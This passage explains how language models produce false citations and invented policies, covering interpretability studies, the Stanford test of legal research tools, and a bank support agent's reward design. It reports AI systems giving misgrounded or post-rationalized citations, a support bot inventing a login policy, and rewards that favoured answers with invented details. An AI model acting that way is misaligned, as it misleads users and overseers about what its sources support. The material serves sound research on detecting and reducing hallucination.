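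Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity. It leaned towards "yes" even for entities in the unknown group, and adding the known direction pushed it slightly further towards "yes". The lawyer in *Mata* asked ChatGPT a similar question about *Varghese*.

### Why Claude named the wrong paper

Lindsey and colleagues traced in more detail what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku answer or abstain. They built an approximate copy of the model out of interpretable features, which are units that tend to respond to a recognizable concept. They used the copy to map which features influenced an answer, then tested the map by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

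One test used the name Michael Batkin, which the model had no information about. When given plain text to continue, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologized and said it could find no record of him. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activated these features, so declining to answer seems to be the model's default in a chat. Features for unfamiliar names activated them more strongly.

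In the question about Michael Jordan's sport, features linked to known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. They also suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, and the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of the sport.

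In the example closest to a false citation, the researchers asked the model for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, the model declined.

Some of the known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model refused to name a paper. Strengthening them for Batson made the model invent an answer. The researchers' explanation is that the model recognized Karpathy's name, which switched off its default refusal even though it could not recall any of his papers. It then gave a plausible title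 from his field. This is the academic version of a case name mismatch, and looking up the title alone would not expose the error.

The two interventions are good evidence for this causal account of the Karpathy answer. But Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features' activity by amounts that were large compared with its normal level. Activating the unknown-name features also did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, so they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successful ones.

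The Karpathy answer also differs from the random sports because the model used real knowledge of his field. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) calls a false answer an "associated hallucination" when it comes from strong but misleading associations with the subject. In its experiments, models produced these answers through a recall process similar to the one behind true answers, which makes them harder to catch with detectors that read a model's activations.

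### A search for a marker of confabulation

If false answers have their own internal marker, a researcher should be able to find it the way Ferrando and colleagues found the unknown direction. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for one in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. He asked it 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. It answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and answered 402 incorrectly. For example, it said West Germany's chancellor from 1969 to 1974 was Konrad Adenauer, who had held the office earlier, instead of Willy Brandt.

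Kazei used a sparse autoencoder to break down the model's hidden state just before the first word of each answer. Refusals had a recognizable set of features, linked to apologies, official-sounding language and the opening word "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". He found no similar marker for wrong answers among the dictionary's 32,768 features. The features most associated with those answers concerned the topic, the phrasing of the question or the format of an answer. He concludes that when this model confabulates, it is answering as it ordinarily does, but with a fact missing.

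This negative result is narrow because Kazei searched one dictionary at one layer, and that dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states. A marker could exist in the other half, or appear only after the model begins to answer.

He also found a direction that separated upcoming refusals from wrong answers, and tested it on 30 questions from each group by pushing the hidden state along it once, just before the answer began. With a push about as large as the hidden state, 97% of the formerly wrong answers opened with refusal wording, but only 30% ended as refusals. The rest still gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with a refusal word, without changing its hidden state, had about the same effect. A strong push the other way turned 77% of the refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of the correct answers stayed correct. So the direction mainly controls how the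 answer opens and doesn't add or remove the fact.

Qwen's default was to try to answer, the opposite of Claude's. It refused only questions about events after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. It refused none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, although it got 102 of them wrong. Mentions of recent dates, rather than a lack of knowledge, apparently triggered the refusals. Llama 3.2 3B, another small model, made by Meta, was far more cautious, refusing 475 of the 487 questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suggests that post-training determines which default a model has.

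Kazei's results partly agree with the Claude study. In both, a false answer used at least some of the same mechanisms as a true one. Lindsey and colleagues did not find a feature for false answers either, and the known-answer features behind the Karpathy mistake were also active for the correct answer about Jordan. The studies' findings differ on what a model does when it recognizes nothing, and Kazei did not test whether familiar names make Qwen more likely to answer.

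### From athletes to court cases

None of these three studies asked about court decisions. If the Claude result applies to the Arizona brief, "Brown v. Colvin" may have been familiar enough to keep the model from declining to answer, because real cases have that name. With no Arizona decision to recall, the model would then have filled in the details from the usual pattern of such citations. This is plausible, but it assumes that case names work like the names of athletes and researchers, and that the unknown tool resembled Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the tool behaved more like Qwen, it could have invented the case without a familiar name. The years 2016, 2018 and 2021 would also have been unlikely to trigger a refusal, since they probably fell before the tool's training cutoff.

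The experiments on familiar names also differ from legal drafting in who supplies the name. In the tests on Gemma and Claude, the researchers put the name in the question and the model added a fact about it. A lawyer usually asks for a case that supports a point, so the model writes the name itself and continues from it. Some of Kazei's questions, such as the one about the West German chancellor, asked Qwen for a name, but he examined the hidden state only before the answer began. The recognition mechanism may work on names the model has just written, but these studies did not test that.

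The refusals in these experiments also came at the start of a reply, whereas a citation may come ten pages into a brief. To abstain there, the model would have to break off an argument just where a citation is expected, and ordinary briefs contain almost no examples of that. Researchers could test this by having an open model continue real briefs from the point where a citation begins. They could measure the known and unknown directions as it writes each case name and see whether adding the unknown direction makes it stop.

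## How systems that search documents still cite false support

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches real records and gives the results to a language model, so the model can cite them instead of relying on its memory. The model seldom has to guess a docket number, for example, because the number is in the retrieved text. The two largest American legal publishers sold such systems as a remedy for hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero".

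In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 order from a federal court in Virginia, and linked to it correctly. But Judge Brinkema wrote that order, and hardly anyone has cited it since. Checking that the case exists would not reveal that the answer is false.

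A typical RAG system finds passages by converting the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and comparing it with the embeddings of stored passages. The system adds the closest passages to the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer. The model adds citations as it writes, or another program adds them afterwards. Each step can introduce its own kind of error.

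### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, ran what they describe as the first preregistered evaluation of such tools, meaning that they published their questions before testing and so could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They wrote or collected 202 queries: 80 on general legal research, 70 on points that vary by court or have changed over time, 22 with a false premise, and 30 on simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. One false-premise query asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel.

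The researchers tested three commercial products. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only articles and guides by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they gave the queries to OpenAI's GPT-4 without document search.

They graded the answers by hand. An answer is incorrect if it contains any false information, and misgrounded if it is correct but cites a source that does not support it. Both count as hallucinations. For example, "there is no right to same-sex marriage in the United States" is incorrect. An answer that says the right exists but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded. Refusals and answers without citations count as incomplete. A fourth person, working only from the written criteria, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed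 with the original grades on 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% | 175 |

The fifth column is calculated from the others by division, and it changes the ranking. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI on overall hallucinations only because it often gave no usable answer. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but when Magesh and colleagues compared only direct answers, the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

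The researchers suggest that Westlaw's hallucination rate is high partly because its answers are long, and each extra statement is another chance to be wrong. A rough calculation partly supports them. If Lexis+ AI kept its error rate per word but wrote 350 words instead of 219, its hallucination rate would rise from 17% to about 26%, closing roughly half the gap with Westlaw. Length can't explain the results for Ask Practical Law AI, which wrote the shortest answers.

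The researchers judged citations only in correct answers, so their figures do not show how many citations were bad overall. They also define "misgrounded" broadly, to include citations to cases that were overruled or came from the wrong jurisdiction.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not built for. The researchers had asked that tool why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case, and it accepted the premise, although she was in the majority. When Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at a law firm, put the question to the Westlaw tool, it corrected the premise.

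The objection was fair. After Thomson Reuters granted access, the researchers also ran their queries on AI-Assisted Research in late May 2024. They rechecked every answer they had graded as a hallucination, which changed almost nothing. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the tool hallucinated at nearly double the rate of Lexis+ AI.

LexisNexis promoted the first version of the study as a victory over Thomson Reuters in a press release, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*. But its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the company's own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate and that the researchers had defined hallucination broadly. He said the promise of hallucination-free citations covered linked citations, which users could open and read. He also pointed to an upgrade in late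 April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing Lexis+ AI.

The dispute over definitions affects the size of the rate more than its importance to a lawyer. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) discusses *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a lawyer's briefs. His staff had used CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. The court noted that the authorities were real but held that this did not absolve him. *Farris* shows that the problem continued after the 2024 products, though an error rate can't be calculated from a single case.

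The study's examples of how answers fail have aged better than its rates of 17% to 33%, which are no longer current. LexisNexis released a new assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and CoCounsel followed in August. With 202 queries, each rate also has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points. The study deliberately used hard questions to test whether RAG had solved the problem, so its rates do not estimate how often the tools fail on a lawyer's everyday queries.

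### The store does not contain the answer

A similarity search always has a closest match, even when no record answers the question. This happened with Judge Wilgarten. Magesh and colleagues think *Luther v. Locke* ranked highly because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the short order used the word "judge" nine times. Unless the system discards weak matches, the model receives a passage that looks like an answer.

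A harder case is a passage that is on the right topic but does not settle the point. *Sufficient Context* (2024) proposes analysing RAG systems by whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question, a stricter requirement than relevance. Suppose a RAG tool had searched for the argument in *Mata v. Avianca* that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for a passenger's claim. It might have found two relevant opinions, one on bankruptcy and one on the time limit, with neither connecting the two subjects. A model that then stated a rule would have to supply the connection itself, and a citation to either opinion for that rule would be misgrounded.

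One remedy is for a system to answer only from its document collection and otherwise abstain. Casetext, the company that first developed CoCounsel, said in 2023 that its controls worked this way, but Magesh and colleagues found no published evidence for the claim. Ask Practical Law AI often abstained, probably because its document collection was small, but the answers it did give were still unreliable. A system needs to recognize which questions its passages can answer, and a high refusal rate alone does not show that it can do this.

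Adding documents can help a tool answer more queries. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool, which could in principle find the material for every query in the study, left far fewer unanswered. But no collection contains an opinion by a fictional judge, so the best answer to a request for one is that the search found nothing. The researchers gave credit for that answer on false-premise questions, and the tools did better on these than on the other categories. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the mistake in the question. This is an improvement on ChatGPT's behaviour in *Mata*, where it produced whatever case the lawyer asked for.

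### The search returns a similar but wrong record

When the right record exists, the search may still rank another above it. If $u$ is the embedding of the question and $v$ the embedding of a passage, a common measure of their closeness is the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Nothing in this formula says which court wrote the passage or whether a later court overruled it. A system has to take those facts from somewhere else.

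The simplest example of this fault is the query about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts while doing something immoral. Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term with similar wording. Another query was a bar exam question in which an airline asks a court to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The question was about negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The tool would have had to identify the legal issue before it could search for the right material.

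Other retrieved records are about the right subject but have no authority over it. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in the tax court. Magesh and colleagues identified the likely causes of each hallucination by comparing the answer with the list of retrieved documents. A hallucination could have several causes, so the columns can add up to more than 100%.

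| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These figures are shares of each tool's hallucinations, not of all its answers. Lexis+ AI's hallucinations most often arose during the search and Westlaw's after it, so the same fix would not help both products equally.

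Magesh and colleagues suggest improving the search by expanding the query with related terms, storing better data on each case's holding and how later courts treated it, and training the search component together with the language model. LexisNexis told LawNext that it already used some similar methods, including data on which cases cite each other and checks against Shepard's, its service for tracking whether a case is still good law.

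Checking whether a cited case has been overruled can miss an overruled case discussed inside it. In a trial run before the main study, Lexis+ AI produced the false statement that courts apply the "undue burden" test to abortion laws. The Supreme Court had abandoned that test in 2022 when it overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overruled and which Shepard's marked with a positive symbol, but the answer relied on that case's description of *Casey*.

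### The model misreads or merges passages

A court opinion reports what the parties argued, what the lower court decided and what earlier cases held, often in words that could pass for the court's own holding. When the software splits an opinion into passages, it can separate a sentence from the words that show whose position it states.

In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, for example, the opinion says that Linden, the company behind the virtual world Second Life, announced that it would "recognize participants' full intellectual property protection". Westlaw's tool copied nearly the whole phrase from the correct page of the opinion, but invented a holding by writing that the court had recognized this protection. For *Robers v. U.S.*, a case on the repayment of fraudulent loans, the tool stated that collateral returned to a lender counts as part of the lost money, the opposite of what the Supreme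 Court held.

Merging combines statements from different sources into one composite record. Westlaw's tool wrongly described *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* as recognizing a federal sentencing statute as unconstitutional. The appeals court in that case rejected this argument. The court also discussed an earlier Supreme Court decision against one application of one subsection of the statute. Both cases are real, but the tool apparently attributed the Supreme Court's result to the appeals court and extended it to the whole statute.

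A system can also confuse different kinds of sources. Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, which it said made certain deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to extend them. Magesh and colleagues think the claim came from a 1996 bankruptcy decision among the search results. If so, the tool presented one judge's statement as the text of a national rule.

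Labelling each passage with its court, date and speaker should make these mistakes less likely. Magesh and colleagues propose better data on cases, among other improvements, but did not test it. They could see which documents the products had passed to the model, but not which excerpts. When an answer contradicts a retrieved case, the model may have misread the passage, never received it, or answered from memory despite having it. To tell which happened, researchers need a model whose internal workings they can inspect.

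### The model's memory overrides the passage

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied cases where the search had done its job and the model still gave a false answer. They used Llama-2-7B-chat, an older open model from Meta, and RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people had marked the hallucinations. (A test with a customer-support agent, described in the next section, likewise removes the search as a source of error.)

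Each layer of such a model has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Earlier research found that some heads mainly copy, and that feed-forward networks hold much of the knowledge from training. Sun and colleagues devised a score for each of these two sources of information.

The external context score measures how closely a head's reading of the passage matches what the model writes. For each new token, the researchers took the 10% of passage tokens to which a head attended most and averaged their final hidden states to get $e$. If $x_n$ is the final hidden state at the current position, the score is $\cos(e, x_n)$. The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction:

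$$\text{JSD}\big(q(x^{\text{before}}) \,\|\, q(x^{\text{after}})\big).$$

Here $q$ converts a hidden state into probabilities for the next word, and JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. The score is high if a feed-forward network changes the hidden state from favouring the judge named in the passage to favouring a more famous judge.

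Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones. Some difference is expected, because the score compares the output with the passage, and a hallucination departs from the passage by definition. The heads most closely tied to hallucination tended to be copying heads, with moderate correlations of 0.41 and 0.46. In the later layers, feed-forward networks changed the prediction more during hallucinated answers than during truthful ones.

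Sun and colleagues then added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the later feed-forward networks. These changes lowered the probability the model gave to truthful answers more than the same changes to other heads and networks did, so both components affect whether the model sticks to the passage. According to their analysis, the more common failure was that the copying heads attended to the right words but the model lost the information later, which means a system may attend to the correct line of an opinion and still not use it.

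Their remedy, called AARF, works while the model is writing. When the two scores together suggest a hallucination, it scales up the output of the copying heads and scales down that of the later feed-forward networks. The method reduced hallucinations somewhat, according to a comparison of the answers by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. The scores also serve as a hallucination detector, which a later section on internal signals covers.

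Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, studied the feed-forward networks in a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured the share of active units in each network and found that it was higher when the model's answer contradicted the passage, mainly in the middle-to-deep layers. ParamMute multiplies the activity in the most affected layers by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, then trains the model to answer correctly and to base its answer on the passage. Reducing the activity in these layers made contradicting answers less probable, which suggests that the layers help cause them.

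Huang and colleagues chose those answers by asking the model each question several times without showing it the passage and keeping its most frequent answer. They labelled that answer unfaithful if it conflicted with the passage. They therefore compared wrong answers from memory with right ones, so some of the difference in activity may come from the answer being wrong rather than from the model ignoring a document.

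ParamMute improved faithfulness by an average of 6.17% on a benchmark of such naturally occurring conflicts and by 54.63% on ConFiQA, which uses passages with deliberately altered facts. The smaller gain is probably the better estimate for a RAG system that searches genuine records.

### Training models to copy

If a model loses information between reading and writing, it might do better to write less of its own. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, noticed that among six models in RAGTruth, those that copied more from the passage hallucinated less. They measured copying in two ways. If $|A|$ is the length of the answer and $|f|$ the length of each copied fragment,

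$$\kappa = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_f |f|, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_f |f|^2.$$

Coverage, $\kappa$, is the share of the answer that is copied text. Density, $\delta$, is higher when the copied fragments are longer. A ten-token answer with copied fragments of four and three tokens has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of 2.5. If the seven copied tokens form a single fragment instead, coverage is the same but density is 4.9.

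Long and colleagues first prompted models to write answers that copied heavily from the source passage. The strictest method let the model only select and reorder its sentences, which made some answers read badly. A looser one had the model draft, criticize and revise its answer until enough of it was copied. The researchers then trained models to prefer such answers, using 365 examples. On FaithEval, which tests whether a model follows the text it is given, the trained Llama-3-8B scored 92.8%. In the same comparison, ParamMute, a method that used 32,580 training examples, scored 68.5%, and prompting the model to rely on the source gave 67.1%.

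The comparison somewhat favours the copying method because 241 of its training examples came from FaithEval. The researchers removed these examples from the test, but the model had still been trained on questions of the same type. On the three parts of ConFiQA, which it was not trained on, the copying model beat ParamMute by about five to nine percentage points.

Both benchmarks use passages that contradict well-known facts, and a model passes by following the passage. This is the right behaviour if the passage is a company's current refund policy and the model remembers an old one, but it is dangerous if the passage comes from an overruled case. Copying would not have prevented the mistake about *Bragg* either, because the tool's words were already close to the source and its only error was attributing them to the wrong speaker. A long quotation does make the support check easier, because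 a reader can search for the exact words in the record.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, examined how three small models, of one to two billion parameters, choose between a passage in the prompt and their memory. One question asked which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on, and the correct answer is Antarctica. One version of the prompt contained a sentence placing the ridge in the Americas, while the other mentioned the Americas in a sentence about heirloom seeds. The models tend to copy from the first type of sentence and to use their memory with the second.

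The researchers averaged the hidden states for each type over thousands of examples and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}.$$

Adding a multiple $\alpha v$ to the hidden state pushes the model towards answering from memory if $\alpha$ is positive and towards copying from the prompt if it is negative. Setting $\alpha$ to $-3$ was enough to make a model copy an unrelated word from the prompt, and this worked at several positions in the input. Restoring the remembered answer required an $\alpha$ of $+30$, worked only at the tokens of the false answer and tended to make the model's output less fluent.

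"Easier" here refers to the size and place of the push, not to how often it succeeded. On one set of questions, the strong push restored the true answer in up to 66% of cases for Gemma 2 2B, while the weak push produced copying in up to 34%. Before any push, the models almost never gave the true answer when the prompt contained a confident false sentence. The instructions told them to copy from the text where possible, which must partly explain this.

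These results seem to conflict with the two studies in which memory overrode the passage, but the materials differ a great deal. Farahani and colleagues used single sentences of 12 to 16 words that stated an answer outright, while RAGTruth includes summaries and longer answers, where a model has more chances to depart from its source. Models may follow a short, direct passage even when it is false, yet answer from memory when the passage is long, even if it is true. If so, pushing a model to copy makes it more dependent on the search, and it will repeat an overruled case more faithfully when the search returns one.

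### Citations attached after the answer

Some systems add citations only after writing the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes two such designs. In the first, the model answers from memory, and a search then looks for documents that agree with the answer. In the second, the model sees retrieved documents before it answers, but a second search supplies the citations. In both designs, the citation cannot show where the statement came from.

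Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions: the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. The last condition is new. Suppose a model knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany and receives two documents, one stating this fact and one praising Berlin's nightlife. If it answers from memory and then cites the first document because it matches, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it instead cites the second because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both unfaithful and incorrect. They call answering from memory and then finding a document to cite post-rationalization, and report that it affected up to 57% of citations in their experiments, even though the model wrote its citations together with the answer.

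The 57% figure is a maximum, and it does not measure how many citations were false. If a reader opens the source and finds the claim there, the claim is supported, however the model chose the citation. Post-rationalization matters more when the source is long and hard to interpret. A model that generates an answer first and then looks for matching words may cite a court opinion that uses the right terms but reaches the opposite result.

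Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool added citations in a second pass. It sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. In one answer about the powers of courts of equity, it stated an exception to the general rule without a citation. The wording appeared in a Missouri appeals decision listed among the search results, which the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled on that point. Westlaw marks such cases with a red flag. The researchers guessed that the tool wrote the sentence first and then suppressed the flagged citation. If so, a safeguard against citing overruled cases removed the only sign that the stated exception was bad law.

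Automatic scoring can also fail to detect a missing citation. Wallat and colleagues describe a question about how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, was in a coma. The response attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which only repeated or described the question, and none to its actual answer, "three months". A score that averages over the citations present could rate this response highly.

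Asking the model to cite as it writes gives it a chance of citing what it used, but the 57% figure shows that this is far from guaranteed. A developer can test whether a cited document influenced the answer by removing or altering the document and running the question again. If the answer stays the same, the document may have had no effect, or another document may have contained the same information. Users of a closed legal product cannot run this test because they do not control what the model receives.

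## Invented company policies in customer support

A customer who doubts a refund rule usually has to ask the company, and a chatbot may be the first to answer. This makes the rule harder to check independently than a legal citation, which a lawyer can look up without using the tool that supplied it. Whether the chatbot can answer correctly depends largely on what its records contain, and two well-known incidents differ in this respect.

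### Air Canada and Cursor

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. Hong and Foster's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* reports that the chatbot said customers could apply before the flight or within 90 days after it. Moffatt paid the full fare to Toronto and applied for a partial refund, but Air Canada's employees told him that the airline did not accept applications after travel. The chatbot had linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, and DWW's legal summary, *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, notes that this page contradicted the chatbot's answer.

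Moffatt claimed $880 from Air Canada. The tribunal said the airline was in effect treating its chatbot as "a separate legal entity" (Law360, *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*). It rejected this defence and awarded him $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (CTV News, *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*).

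The chatbot's answer linked to a page that stated the correct rule, which makes this a misgrounded citation. Air Canada could have caught the error by comparing the answer with the linked page. But Moffatt asked his question less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been an older, scripted type. A script with an outdated line would give the same wrong answer. The case is therefore better evidence of a company's duty to check its chatbot than of how language models fail.

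The second incident certainly involved AI. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in April 2025, Cursor, a programming assistant made by the startup Anysphere, was logging customers out when they switched between devices. When they wrote to customer support, "Sam" replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. There was no such policy, and Sam was a bot. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Anysphere cofounder Michael Truell apologized on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

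This policy was a phantom record. It did not exist, so the bot could not have found it in any document. The documents it could search probably didn't contain the real explanation either, since the company was still looking for the bug. A better search would not have helped. The bot should have said it had no record of a policy change, or passed the question to a person.

### What operators can see and the agent cannot

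Sometimes the right answer is on record, but only employees can see it. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at T-Tech, where the researchers work. They built a support agent (a language model that can call software tools) for a bank's referral scheme, which pays bonuses when customers invite friends. The agent can look up a customer's applications and offers and search a knowledge base of 12 files of rules and help articles.

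The company had many past replies by human operators that could serve as training examples. To check them, the researchers used a program built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and searched for each one in the knowledge base and the recorded customer data. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims. About half of the rest concerned missing or incomplete customer records, and the others concerned general rules or service procedures. In one reply, an operator told a customer to wait 96 hours for a status update, a rule that was not in the knowledge base until an editor added it.

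Most of the unverified claims were probably true, since a manual review suggested that operators had made errors in at most about 5% of the examples. The estimate that a quarter of claims lacked full support is also probably too high, because the researchers tuned the program to miss as few gaps as possible. In a test on 100 examples, 66% of the gaps it reported were real, and it found 90% of the real ones. If those rates hold for all 8,680 claims, the true share without full support is nearer 18%.

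Training a customer support model on human operators' replies is risky even when every claim in them is true. Suppose an operator reads a customer's file and writes that the bonus will arrive on Friday. If the model is trained on this reply but is not given the file, it learns to state payment dates without a source. Correcting the operators' replies would not remove this kind of error, because it arises when operators have records that the model lacks.

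### A reward for claims the agent can check

Stoianov and colleagues treated each operator reply as a list of claims to verify, and used only the verified ones as targets. They trained Qwen3.6-27B with a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes eight responses to the same conversation, each response receives a reward, and training makes those above the group's average more likely. For responses that contain text, the reward is

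$$R = \min\big(1,\; p\,(0.3 + 0.7\,c_{\text{eff}}) + r_{\text{ret}}\big)\; w_{\text{rule}}\, w_{\text{traj}}.$$

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $p$ | Precision, from 0 to 1: how well the evidence retrieved in this conversation supports the answer's factual claims |
| $c_{\text{eff}}$ | Coverage, from 0 to 1: how many of the operator's verified claims the answer includes, normally with a lower limit if it misses what the customer wanted |
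| $r_{\text{ret}}$ | A search bonus of $0.2\,p\,q$, where $q$ is the share of the relevant knowledge-base sections that the agent retrieved |
| $w_{\text{rule}}$ | A factor between 1 and 0.4 that falls as the answer breaks more, or more serious, response rules |
| $w_{\text{traj}}$ | A factor that falls below 1 for very long or malformed output |

Suppose an operator's reply contains four verified claims, and the agent has retrieved every relevant section ($q = 1$). Answer A includes two of the four and nothing else, so $p = 1$ and $c_{\text{eff}} = 0.5$. Answer B includes all four and adds two details that have no source, so four of its six claims have support. Taking $p$ as the share of supported claims, B has $p \approx 0.67$ and $c_{\text{eff}} = 1$. If neither breaks a rule, the rewards are

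$$R_A = 1 \times (0.3 + 0.35) + 0.2 = 0.85, \qquad R_B \approx 0.67 \times 1 + 0.13 = 0.80.$$

The shorter answer gets the higher reward. The rules forbid telling an invited friend how large the inviter's bonus is. If A also did that, $w_{\text{rule}}$ would be 0.7 and the reward would fall to about 0.60, even though the bonus amount is correct.

An earlier version of the reward used the harmonic mean $2pc/(p+c)$, where $c$ is coverage, instead of $p(0.3 + 0.7c_{\text{eff}})$. With the harmonic mean and the same search bonus, A would score about 0.87 and B about 0.93, so training would favour B, which has two invented details. Replacing the harmonic mean cut the share of answers flagged for hallucination from 17.2% to 12.3% in the researchers' tests.

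They also tested whether using unverified operator claims as targets does harm. When the reward was the harmonic mean alone and coverage counted every operator claim, a judge flagged 39.1% of the trained model's answers. Counting only verified claims reduced this to 32.5%. This was their closest test of the danger of copying operators, since they never trained a model to imitate the original replies. They did train one on replies rewritten to remove unsupported claims, but it addressed the customer's need in only 55.2% of cases. Some of the deleted claims were probably the ones the customer needed.

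### Fewer unsupported claims, but more missed questions

The main test used 500 conversations that an older bot had failed to handle. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged whether each answer contained an unsupported claim, distorted or contradicted the evidence, or broke a response rule. It also judged whether each outcome, including clarifying questions and transfers to a person, addressed the customer's need. Intent match is the share of all outcomes that did.

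| Model | Text answers flagged | Intent match | Conversations given a text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B before training | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 86.0% | 71.7% |
| Qwen after supervised fine-tuning | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Qwen after GRPO | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. The researchers used example answers from GPT-5.5, after removing those flagged for hallucination, so the 13.6% did not come from imitating human operators.

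The GRPO agent's flagged rate is lower, but it also answers more often, so flagged answers fall only from about 8.2% to 7.6% of all conversations. Intent match falls by nearly nine percentage points. An agent can lower its flagged rate by saying something true that doesn't answer the question, such as when a status will update if the customer asked when a bonus will arrive. The untrained model had the highest intent match in the table, but most of its answers contained false or rule-breaking statements.

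GRPO training also reduced invented material much more than misreadings of the evidence. GPT-5.5 flagged 6.0% of the fine-tuned model's answers for using knowledge from outside the evidence, compared with 0.8% of the GRPO agent's. Flags for distorting the evidence fell only from 10.2% to 8.0%.

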